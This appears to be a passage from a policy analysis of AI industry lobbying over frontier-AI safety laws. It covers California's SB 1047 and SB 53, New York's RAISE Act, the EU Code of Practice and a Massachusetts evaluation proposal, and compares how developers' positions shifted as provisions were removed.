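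| Criminal penalties | An officer could face prosecution for leaving a remote danger out of a sworn certificate | Perjury requires a knowing falsehood; legislators dropped the clause that month |
| Civil liability | New duties, penalties and shutdown orders go beyond tort law | Right about the remedies, less so about the standard of care |
| California's economy | The state ranked ninth for new technology businesses in 2023, and developers will leave | Wiener held that the bill covered anyone doing business in California; the firm answered that the text did not say so |
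| Vagueness | "Reasonable assurance" has no clear meaning, and the definition of AI could cover ordinary tools | Fair about the assurance standard, weak about the definition |
| Kill switch | Hackers could exploit it, and the duty covers models outside the developer's control | A developer could comply by turning off its own servers |
| Open models | The bill does not protect them, and its advisory committee can only add burdens | Overstated, since the shutdown duty probably already exempted downloaded copies |

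The firm also argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it burdened trade between states far more than it benefited California. But it claimed in the same letter that developers could avoid the bill by moving out of the state. If they could, that burden would have been smaller.

Wiener had complained that neither firm had sent him detailed proposals, although he had asked Y Combinator for comments in 2023. Andreessen Horowitz's reply contained no amendments either. Anthropic, which expected to have to comply, had sent a list of specific changes ten days earlier. Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, said in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that some of the AI companies that received early drafts offered "very substantive engagement", but that venture capital groups in California declined to suggest edits and later paid to fight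 the bill. Investors may know less than developers about which wording would work, but an opponent who would accept a better version of a bill usually has a reason to propose changes.

### Whether startups crossed the threshold

As evidence that startups exceeded $100 million, Andreessen Horowitz cited several that had raised more than that to train their models. But the bill counted only the cost of computing power for a single model, so a startup could raise $300 million and spend it on salaries and several smaller models without training a model the bill covered.

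The firm also counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ operations, up from none 16 months earlier, and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. But 3 × 10²⁵ was the bill's threshold for fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The three models were Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4, none of which came from the kind of startup the firm said it was defending. Google, Meta and OpenAI had trained these models from scratch, so the threshold that applied was 10²⁶ operations, and none of the models reached it.

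Andreessen Horowitz cited Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing, to argue that the bill would soon cover many startups. But for newly trained models, cheaper computing would have reduced the bill's coverage by bringing their training costs below its $100 million threshold. The firm had a better point about fine-tuning, which had no dollar threshold until the August amendments.

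Later data support part of the forecast. Large models did multiply, and by June 2025 Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counted more than 30 above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. Only three were above 10²⁶ in May 2026, according to the Epoch estimates that CSIS cites. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) starts with the largest American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Anthropic and Musk's xAI were startups not long ago but have since spent billions of dollars.

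The number could still grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028. The forecast counts models, not companies, and one developer can release several a year. It also predates Kaplan's disclosure that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶.

New York's RAISE Act might have covered at least one startup. Transformer pointed out that the version legislators passed in June 2025 applied to any company that had spent over $100 million on training compute, even one without revenue. Safe Superintelligence, the company of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was thought to fit that description. The final law's $500 million revenue threshold exempts such a company from most of the duties.

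### What a portfolio stood to lose

Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that it managed investments in nearly 100 AI companies. Suppose it owned 10 percent of each, and five of them each trained a covered model. At $1.5 million per model, its share of the compliance costs would be $750,000. If its AI holdings were worth $5 billion, a 1 percent fall in their value would cost the firm $50 million. An investor therefore has much more reason to worry about a law's effect on the whole industry's prospects than about the cost of audits.

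Investors also hold their stakes for a long time. In a letter asking Newsom for a veto, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA (2024)) said that venture funds generally last ten to fifteen years. A fund that backed a small company in 2024 might still own part of it in the late 2030s, when the company could be large enough to be regulated. The association warned of uncertainty, "high compliance costs" and liability, which are objections that would have applied to almost any AI bill, and it did not name any provision of SB 1047.

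### Startups that build on other companies' models

More than 140 founders signed Y Combinator's letter of June 2024. *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reported that about half of the companies the incubator supported were by then AI-related. According to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*, the founders objected to making developers liable for misuse, to a fixed compute threshold, to the "killswitch" and to vague terms.

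Some claims in the letter that founders signed against the bill were wrong. Wiener's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* quotes its warnings that the bill could apply to Google's search algorithm, which the thresholds made very unlikely, and that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Founders who believed these claims had good reason to sign, so the signatures are weak evidence of how founders would have judged the bill's actual text.

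Engine (2024), a non-profit that represents startups, agreed with Wiener that the bill would at first apply to only a handful of developers. But it argued that startups benefit when those developers compete on price and quality, and that penalties that discouraged training or publishing models would leave startups with fewer to choose from. A startup that spends $1 million a year on access to models would pay $200,000 more if weaker competition raised prices by 20 percent, even if it never had to file a report. Andreessen Horowitz added that startups could suddenly lose a model they relied on if a court ordered its developer to shut it down.

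The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched with dozens of companies and universities, likewise warned that SB 1047 would limit startups' access to advanced models and make them more dependent on proprietary ones. This is a plausible reason for an exempt company to oppose a ban on risky releases. Andreessen Horowitz, however, backed the 2025 moratorium, which would have blocked most state rules on AI, and concern about access to models is a poor reason to support such a broad measure.

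### Regulating uses instead of models

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches popular online AI courses, objected to SB 1047 on principle. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng argued that regulators should control applications, such as risky uses in healthcare, rather than the underlying technology. Ng compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and whose manufacturer can't ensure that nobody uses it in a bomb. Engine also wanted rules for harmful outputs and high-risk applications. Andreessen Horowitz credited American success in software to a tradition of leaving developers alone until their products reach the public.

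The argument works well for a hiring tool, because a regulator can find and correct its maker and users. It works less well for a biological weapon, because a terrorist will ignore a rule about uses and the model's developer may be the only party able to act beforehand. Governments do restrict some dangerous materials, such as explosives and certain pathogens, before anyone misuses them. But people can hold Ng's view without any financial stake in it. Think tanks with no investments to protect signed the open-source coalition letter that R Street's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* reproduces.

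Europe regulates both AI models and their uses, and businesses there opposed both sets of rules. On 3 July 2025, a week before the Commission published the Code of Practice, the heads of 46 companies and associations asked for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act, including the rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses. SpaceDaily reported that the signatories included Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the chip-equipment maker ASML. Silicon Canals reported that they belonged to the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of more than 120 companies, and called the pause a "clock-stop". Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission was not offering a general grace period at that stage.

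Most of these companies, unlike Mistral, had no general-purpose model to regulate. They were exposed mainly to the rules on high-risk uses, which the EU later postponed. The letter suggests that a law regulating uses of AI would have met at least as much resistance as SB 1047, because it would have placed duties on airlines and carmakers as well as on a few AI developers. It does not show that Ng or Engine was insincere, since neither wrote it.

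### Advertising against the RAISE Act

The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that Andreessen Horowitz backs, led much of the advertising against the RAISE Act, and its Google advertisements about the bill appeared more than six million times. Transformer found that one of the group's lobbying contracts covered "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting people and organising petitions. The AI Alliance told legislators that the bill would effectively block the release of frontier open-source models in New York by making developers liable for uses they could not control.

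From November 23, 2025, the Alliance also ran advertisements on Meta's platforms titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". Field (2025), in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, reported that the advertisements may have reached more than two million people. The Alliance's members included New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth and Carnegie Mellon. Field asked these and several other universities whether they knew about the campaign, and none commented before publication.

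Their silence does not show whether they agreed. An association's staff usually hear most from the members with the most at stake, which for a frontier AI bill are the few that train or publish large models. A university that joined to work on shared datasets has little reason to quarrel with Meta or IBM over a letter to legislators, and may not know about it. The association can still present its whole membership as a broad coalition. Hugging Face, which Field also lists as a member, had supported the goals of SB 1047 in 2024 and asked for changes, while the Alliance favoured a veto. Companies can also benefit, because an association can take a harder line than they would want to under their own names.

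### The campaign against Alex Bores

Opponents of SB 1047 had said openly that they feared regulation would later reach more companies. Andreessen Horowitz saw no guarantee that California's new regulator would not extend its authority to startups. Engine thought legislators might lower the thresholds over time to cover more companies, and compared this to the history of the federal income tax. It also feared that more companies would be covered even if regulators raised the thresholds to follow the frontier. That is less likely. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest model's compute would cover a fairly constant number of models, about 15.

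Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in initial funding. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, the AI search company Perplexity, Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The bills do regulate OpenAI, so not all of the backers were outsiders. The group promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" and "those who support that agenda", according to Newsio's *Here’s what’s in the RAISE Act* (2025).

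The group's most prominent target was Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. The group said it supported regulation but wanted Congress to lead (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Bores warned that the spending would deter other legislators. Groups partly funded by Anthropic then spent even more to support him (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

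| Campaign in New York | Spending | Source |
|---|---|---|
| American Innovators Network, lobbying contracts, 2025 | More than $250,000 | Transformer |
| American Innovators Network, digital advertising on the RAISE Act and other bills, 2025 | More than $100,000 | Transformer |
| AI Alliance, advertising against the RAISE Act, 2025 | $17,000 to $25,000 | Field |
| Leading the Future, against Bores, 2026 | $8 million | Rogelberg |
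| Groups favouring AI safety rules, for Bores, 2026 | $19 million | Rogelberg |

Leading the Future spent about twenty times as much against Bores as the two other groups are known to have spent against the bill. The RAISE Act was already law by the primary on June 23, 2026, and defeating Bores, its sponsor, could not repeal it, so the cost of complying with it can't explain the campaign. Fear of future laws can. If a rule would cost the donors and their companies $1 billion, spending $8 million to oppose it pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that rule by 0.8 percentage points.

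Bores would have had only one vote in Congress, so much of the value of spending against him had to come from its effect on other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, head of the Chamber of Progress, a trade association that opposed both bills, told Rogelberg that such spending was partly about "sending a signal". Legislators who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input would learn that they could become targets. The group's choice of target fits this account. Micah Lasher, who won with 39 percent of the vote, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), but NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* noted that most of the AI money was focused on Bores.

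The advertising probably did not decide the race. Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, gave $10 million to support Lasher, who was already expected to win. Nathan Calvin told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Lasher promised to pursue similar AI rules. Two weeks later, Illinois enacted a stricter law than New York's. In November, most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

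Leading the Future failed as a deterrent, but it can still show what its donors feared. They seem to have opposed the bills more because of the precedent they would set than because of present compliance costs or access to open models, although investors feared that precedent partly because of their own portfolios. Founders who signed Y Combinator's letter had a more immediate concern about the supply of models, and some founders had simply been told that they might go to jail.

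## What happened when provisions were removed

Between 2024 and 2026, legislators removed many of the provisions that opponents had complained about, which makes it possible to check whose opposition faded afterwards.

| Text | What changed | Date | Who supported it or softened | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | No Frontier Model Division or perjury clause; far less pre-harm enforcement | August 15, 2024 | Anthropic | OpenAI, U.S. Chamber of Commerce, California Chamber of Commerce |
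| SB 53, compared with SB 1047 | No damages, ban on risky releases or shutdown duty | 2025 | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI; California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet slightly | Chamber of Progress, Andreessen Horowitz |
| SB 53, late changes | No audits; maximum penalty cut from $10 million to $1 million | September 5, 2025 | Anthropic endorsed it three days later | The main trade associations |
| RAISE Act | No ban on risky releases; penalties cut by 90 percent | Agreed December 2025, signed March 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Leading the Future |
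| EU Code of Practice | More detail, but fewer risks that every provider had to assess | November 2024 to July 2025 | Google | Meta |

### SB 1047 in August 2024

Calvin explained the changes on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. They removed the Frontier Model Division but moved its three main jobs to the existing Government Operations Agency, which would update the compute threshold, issue safety guidance and write rules for auditors. They kept the board that was to supervise the division and expanded it from five members to nine.

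Some amendments made the bill stricter. Developers would have to publish redacted protocols and audit reports, the rules for auditors became binding, and auditors could face penalties for knowingly misrepresenting their findings. Wiener said the amendments addressed the industry's "core concerns" but not every request, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

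Anthropic's position is the easiest to test, because it had sent legislators a detailed list three weeks earlier.

| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the August amendments did |
|---|---|
| End most enforcement before harm | Limited penalties, but kept early injunctions |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but moved its main powers elsewhere |
| Make the quality of a safety plan relevant to liability | Agreed |
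| Remove the rule on uniform prices for models and computing power | Agreed |
| Remove references to perjury | Agreed |
| Relax the duty to specify tests before training | Moved the duty to before release |
| Remove customer checks by computing clusters | Kept them |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Kept the 72-hour limit |
| Narrow whistleblower protection | Eased the rules for contractors only |

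In July, Anthropic promised to support the bill only if legislators made all the changes it requested. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, and that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours".

Lower direct costs cannot explain this shift, because Anthropic had already said in July that the burden of a safety plan was reasonable, and the amended bill still required the plan, the tests and the yearly audit. The main change was that companies were much less likely to be penalized for precautions that officials judged inadequate.

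Anthropic's remaining worries were also mostly about discretion. Auditors would have to check compliance with the whole bill, including the duty of reasonable care, so they might judge a company's precautions before any harm occurred. The attorney general could still seek an injunction at that stage. Anthropic thought these burdens would be manageable if officials used their powers judiciously. It wrote that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were better established.

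OpenAI sent its letter opposing the bill on the same day. In it, OpenAI mentioned the Board of Frontier Models but not the abolished division, which suggests it had read the amended version. Its main objection was that the federal government should regulate frontier AI, and none of the August amendments could have met that objection. OpenAI had been talking to Wiener's staff for several months, so its private view of the bill may have softened without changing its public position.

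The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) followed a day later and called the bill premature. It did not mention the amendments, and none of its complaints concerned the division or the perjury clause. On August 23 the California Chamber of Commerce acknowledged that the changes had "touched on certain concerns", including perjury, but wrote that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. If the group meant this literally, the provisions it listed were not the deciding reason for its opposition. But it may have been overstating its position, because it was lobbying legislators shortly before a floor vote, when admitting that an amendment had helped would have weakened its case.

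Anthropic predicted in July that the bill would win wider support if it dropped provisions that Anthropic thought did little for safety and caused much of the opposition. The August amendments left many of those provisions in place, so they only partly tested this prediction.

### SB 53 in 2025

SB 53 was a better test because Wiener built it around the parts of SB 1047 that Anthropic had wanted to keep. The bill would require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it would not let the attorney general sue for damages or stop the release of a risky model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a July 16 hearing, explains that developers would have to disclose whether they could shut down a model but would not need to have that ability. The committee added yearly outside audits but delayed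 them until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow.

On September 5, legislators removed SB 53's requirements for audits and for the disclosure about shutdown. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, ended the attorney general's power to change which developers the bill covered, and allowed developers to keep assessments of models used internally out of public view. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

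The committee's second *SB 53 (Wiener)* analysis (2025), dated September 11, lists the positions of more than 60 groups:

- The supporters included Anthropic, labour unions, the University of California and many AI safety and child protection groups. Anthropic was the only frontier developer among them.
- The opponents were the Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Consumer Technology Association, the Los Angeles County Business Federation and a business software association.
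- The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, TechNet and the Insights Association opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further.

No frontier developer appeared among the opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce had also softened its position slightly, from strongly opposing SB 1047 to asking for changes to SB 53. But the Chamber and the coalition of technology associations that joined it had already taken that position in July, and they did not change it after the September concessions. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

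The Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet credited the amendments with "meaningful improvements" but still requested many changes. They wanted 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty, and said a $1 million fine was excessive for what could be a paperwork error. They also objected to special whistleblower rules for one industry and to quarterly reports on models used internally. They wanted the bill to exclude models that other companies had substantially modified, and opponents of SB 1047 had made a similar request.

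One of the opponents' complaints was that SB 53 exempted small companies that might build dangerous models. A year earlier, the Chamber of Commerce had warned that SB 1047 would hurt startups. It had also argued then that size is a poor measure of danger, so the two positions can be consistent, but satisfying the complaint about SB 53 would have brought more companies under the law. Another objection seems to have been out of date. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the Chamber of Progress's criticism of a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, but the bill's September text had no such threshold.

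Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on September 8 and praised it for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It wrote that the requirements would formalise what it and many competitors already did, and would stop rivals from gaining an advantage by cutting back on safety. It also suggested making the rules stricter later by requiring more detail about tests and letting regulators update the requirements. This is hard to reconcile with a general fear of setting a precedent, although Anthropic had objected in 2024 to giving a new agency that kind of discretion.

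Other developers accepted the law without campaigning for it. OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose the revised bill, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures*. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reported that after Newsom signed it, Meta called it "a positive step" and OpenAI was "pleased" that it offered a path towards harmonisation with federal rules. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, whose members include some of these companies, had asked Newsom to veto it. Meta also announced a super PAC to fight AI legislation, according to NBC News' *California bill regulating top AI companies signed into law*.

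OpenAI's reaction still casts doubt on the reason it gave in 2024. SB 53 was also a state law on catastrophic risk, to be enforced by the attorney general, so an objection to state regulation as such should have applied equally to it. OpenAI could reply that SB 53 lets California accept a federal standard for incident reports, which makes it easier to fit into a national system. But OpenAI probably cared more about the content of SB 1047 than it admitted in its letter.

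Andreessen Horowitz changed its tone but not its main objection. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, credited SB 53 with "some thoughtful provisions" for startups but criticised it for regulating how developers build AI. That objection would apply to any frontier safety law, however light.

### The RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 kept SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases. It set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

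In December, Governor Hochul crossed out the bill's text and proposed a replacement almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that she threatened to veto the bill otherwise. AI companies had been asking for this alignment, and industry lobbyists argued for uniform state laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Hochul herself objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

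The sponsors won some concessions before Hochul signed the bill on December 19. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that developers would have 72 hours, as in the original, to report any incident they reasonably believed had occurred. Safety plans would have to describe in detail how a developer "handles" risks, where California requires them to describe how it "approaches" them. But the ban on unsafe releases was gone, and coverage now depended on revenue instead of computing costs, which exempted some foreign developers from most duties.

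Legislators introduced the agreed changes on January 6, 2026, and Hochul signed them on March 27. The final penalties are a tenth of the original ones, and the law takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It would otherwise have taken effect on March 19, 2026.

The reaction to the amended RAISE Act was friendlier than the one to SB 1047. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support while asking for a federal law. In its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), the local industry group Tech:NYC welcomed the alignment with California as a way to reduce "patchwork policy". Some safety advocates complained that the amendments had considerably weakened the bill, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Leading the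 Future kept attacking Bores, the bill's sponsor, after he had accepted most of what the industry wanted.

### The European Code

The EU's Code of Practice went through four public versions: a brief first draft in November 2024, longer drafts in December and March, and the final text in July 2025. The Code gained detail over time, so it did not simply become weaker. But the March draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that every provider had to assess to a list that providers only had to consider.

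In February 2025, senior executives at Google and Meta publicly criticised the draft. Google later signed the final text and Meta refused. The revisions may have helped persuade Google, but they can't fully explain its decision, because the AI Act bound Google either way. There were also too many changes to tell which of them mattered.

### How much direct cost the changes removed

The Future Society's estimate roughly indicates what some of the deleted duties would have cost. External evaluation accounts for €410,000 of its €1.41 million total for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. An audit is different work, so this figure only approximates its cost.

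| Change | Estimated direct saving | Other effects on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Close to zero | Far lower risk of penalties before harm |
| SB 53, September 2025 | About $440,000 a year, but only from 2030 | Maximum penalty $9 million lower |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | Probably none | No ban on releases; penalties 90 percent lower |
| EU Code's exemptions from external evaluation | Up to €410,000 per model | Less risk of waiting for an evaluator |

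The estimate for New York could even be negative. The amended law requires a transparency report for each new model, and large developers must each pay a proportional share of the new oversight office's costs. If that office cost $5 million a year and five developers split the cost equally, each would pay $1 million, about two thirds of the Future Society's total. Aligning the law with California's lets a developer reuse most of its documents, but that probably saves less than $1 million.

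Companies welcomed the New York amendments even though their direct costs may have risen. Anthropic's shift on SB 1047 also followed changes that barely reduced testing or paperwork. In both cases, legislators had reduced the state's power to judge a developer's precautions and punish it for getting them wrong. This is evidence that developers opposed the bills because of liability and uncertainty rather than direct cost. The New York change also removed a possible delay, since developers no longer had to hold back a model that a court might consider too risky.

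A lower penalty can also save a developer more than a cancelled audit. If a developer saw a 10 percent chance each year of paying the maximum first penalty under SB 53, the cut from $10 million to $1 million would save it an average of $900,000 a year, about twice the estimated cost of the audit.

### Other reasons positions changed

Legislators removed several provisions at once, so nobody can isolate the effect of each one. SB 53 dropped the release ban, the shutdown duty and suits for damages. OpenAI and Meta might have accepted a bill that kept one of the three, but no legislature gave them that option.

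The politics had also changed. Newsom's experts had recommended transparency rules, SB 53 followed their report, and the state Senate had passed an early version by 37 votes to none. A company that expected Newsom to sign SB 53 had less reason to fight it, even if it disliked the bill. By the time Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and companies could accept a state law while hoping that the federal government would override it.

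Safety frameworks had become more common too. Senator Scott Wiener's office described SB 53 as codifying commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. Companies that adopted frameworks late may have found the law easier to accept for this reason. This explains less about OpenAI, which already had its Preparedness Framework when it opposed SB 1047.

Finally, a company may support a bill because it fears a worse one. If the original RAISE Act would have cost a developer $40 million and had an even chance of becoming law without a deal, the developer's expected loss was $20 million. A deal that cost $3 million was better, even for a developer that would have opposed the $3 million version had New York proposed it first. But if Hochul's reported veto threat was real, the original bill was much less likely to become law. If its chance was below 7.5 percent, the same developer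 would have done better to let the talks fail.

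## How the same companies acted elsewhere and later

A company that softens its opposition after a bill is amended may only be bargaining, so it helps to look at how it responded to similar requests from other governments. Between 2024 and 2026, the largest developers often accepted duties in one place that they fought in another. They faced many of the same duties several times, first as voluntary promises, then as European rules and state bills.

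### Six developers and six texts

In May 2024, while SB 1047 was before the California legislature, sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds.

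That last promise resembles the most disputed clause of SB 1047, which would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. By August, three of the companies that had made the promise were fighting the bill. Under the Seoul commitments, however, each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them, and nobody can fine it for misjudging. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general challenge that judgement in court.

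SB 1047 would have required much the same tests that companies had promised to run, so it would have added a large direct cost only for a company that did not plan to fully keep its promise.

"Not established" in the table means the company has no known public position of its own, though a trade association may have spoken for it.

| Developer | Seoul commitments, 2024 | SB 1047, 2024 | EU Code, 2025 | SB 53, 2025 | RAISE Act, 2025 | Massachusetts evaluations, 2026 |
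|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Made them | Opposed | Signed | Asked for EU signatories to count as compliant; welcomed the final law | Supported the amended version | Opposes |
| Anthropic | Made them | Asked for changes, then said the benefits likely outweighed the costs | Signed | Endorsed | Supported the amended version | Supports |
| Google | Made them | Opposed | Signed, with criticism | Not established | Not established | At odds with Anthropic |
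| Meta | Made them | Opposed | Refused | Did not publicly oppose the revised bill; called the law a positive step | Objected to the original; later view not established | Not established |
| Microsoft | Made them | Not established | Signed | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| xAI | Made them | Elon Musk backed it; company position not established | Signed the safety chapter only | Not established | Not established | Not established |

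In 2023, Microsoft proposed stricter rules than those in SB 1047. It wanted a new regulator to license powerful models before deployment, and to license the data centres that train them, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026).

### OpenAI and the European Code

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing that the federal government should make the rules. A year later, while SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state law if the developer had signed the EU's Code of Practice or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. Its chief global affairs officer made the request in a letter to Governor Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), and wrote that the Code "already creates requirements similar to many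 being contemplated in California". OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code.

Repeating the work for California would have been cheap, though OpenAI may simply have objected to doing it twice, which is a fair complaint. By The Future Society's estimate, a developer that had to redo all of its documentation and quality management would have spent €360,000, or about $390,000. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) wrote that "large firms can absorb those costs" and asked the state to spare startups, which the pending version of SB 53 already largely did.

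Duplication also doesn't explain why OpenAI asked for credit for signing the Code rather than for following it. A developer could have signed the Code and then broken it, and California would have had nothing to enforce. It could also have followed the Code only for the models it offered in Europe. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Code is not binding. The federal route was even looser, because an agreement to let an agency test models for national security risks does not oblige a company to publish a safety framework or protect whistleblowers.

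California accepted only a small part of the idea. SB 53 allows for a federal standard, but it gives developers no credit for signing the European Code.

The letter is evidence against the idea that compliance costs drove OpenAI's opposition to state bills. OpenAI said it was about to do much of the work anyway, under a European law with much larger fines. A legal duty in California would have added little beyond a second enforcer.

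### Meta's refusal

Meta made the Seoul commitments and published a framework in February 2025, but refused to sign the Code that July. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, cited "legal uncertainties" and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

The Seoul commitments fill a couple of pages and concern severe risks, while the Code also has chapters on transparency and copyright. The copyright rules were controversial, but if they had been Meta's only objection, it could have signed just the safety chapter, as xAI did.

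Refusing to sign the Code also may not save Meta money, because the AI Act applies to the company anyway. Meta now has to show compliance another way, which could easily mean more work for its lawyers. Refusing saves money only if Kaplan was right that the Code requires much more than the Act.

Meta may also have wanted to show that it opposed Europe's whole approach to AI. Kaplan wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", and a company with that view has reason to worry that signing the Code would help make it a model for other governments. Nothing Meta has published proves that this was its motive.

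Meta's later positions are more consistent than its record on Seoul and the Code suggests. It seems more willing to pay for testing than to wait for someone else's permission. Meta welcomed SB 53, which lets developers decide what their safety frameworks contain. Pielemeier and colleagues found that by 2026 Meta rejected government review before release and argued that delay "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. Yet it also proposed that companies give the government models that were still being trained, along with technical staff, which would cost the companies real money.

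### The split over Massachusetts

In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate added frontier AI rules to an economic development bill. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reported that leading developers would have to let independent evaluators assess the catastrophic risks of their models at least every 120 days. The evaluators would check whether the models could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or do $1 billion in property damage. Their findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt AI development. The rules would apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and carry fines of up to $3 million, according to *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026), a summary by the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN.

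Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI objected, and The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Google sided with OpenAI.

OpenAI supports another part of the same bill, a yearly compliance audit by outsiders like the one in Illinois. Donnie Fowler, who runs its state policy, told Ryan that the Illinois audit was like an annual car inspection, which checks the brake lights and windscreen wipers, while the Massachusetts evaluations were more like dismantling the engine and putting it back together. The analogy is a good one, but it can also be used to argue for the evaluations, because checking the lights and wipers would not reveal a cracked engine block. An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework, whereas a Massachusetts evaluator would assess whether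 the model is dangerous, regardless of what the framework requires.

The evaluations cost too little to explain the disagreement. The Future Society estimates that an external evaluation of a very large model would cost about $440,000, including a probable second attempt. Three a year would cost $1.3 million, which a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue earns in about 14 minutes. If five models each needed three evaluations a year, the total would be a little over an hour's revenue.

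Delay is a more serious worry, and the one OpenAI stated. It warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks legislators feared. The state could not block a release, so any delay would have to come from the developer's own caution or from staff being busy with evaluators. If a one-month delay costs such a developer $208 million, as assumed earlier, even a 1 percent chance of that delay is an expected loss of about $2 million, more than the cost of the evaluations.

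Some published findings could also hurt a developer in court, though OpenAI did not mention this risk. A finding that a model could help kill 50 people would be valuable evidence for anyone who later sued the developer for negligence, while a finding that the company had followed its own rules would more likely help the defence.

OpenAI stated its general principle on July 15, before the Senate voted. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote that states should not conduct "highly technical reviews" that federal experts could handle better. This is consistent with OpenAI's 2024 letter and with its support for third-party reviews in a federal bill, which CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The principle applies less well to the Massachusetts bill, because the evaluators there would be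 outside organisations, not state officials. Google's federal proposal is similar to OpenAI's position. As Pielemeier and colleagues describe it, developers would certify themselves before a major release, and auditors would at first check mainly whether a company had followed its stated process.

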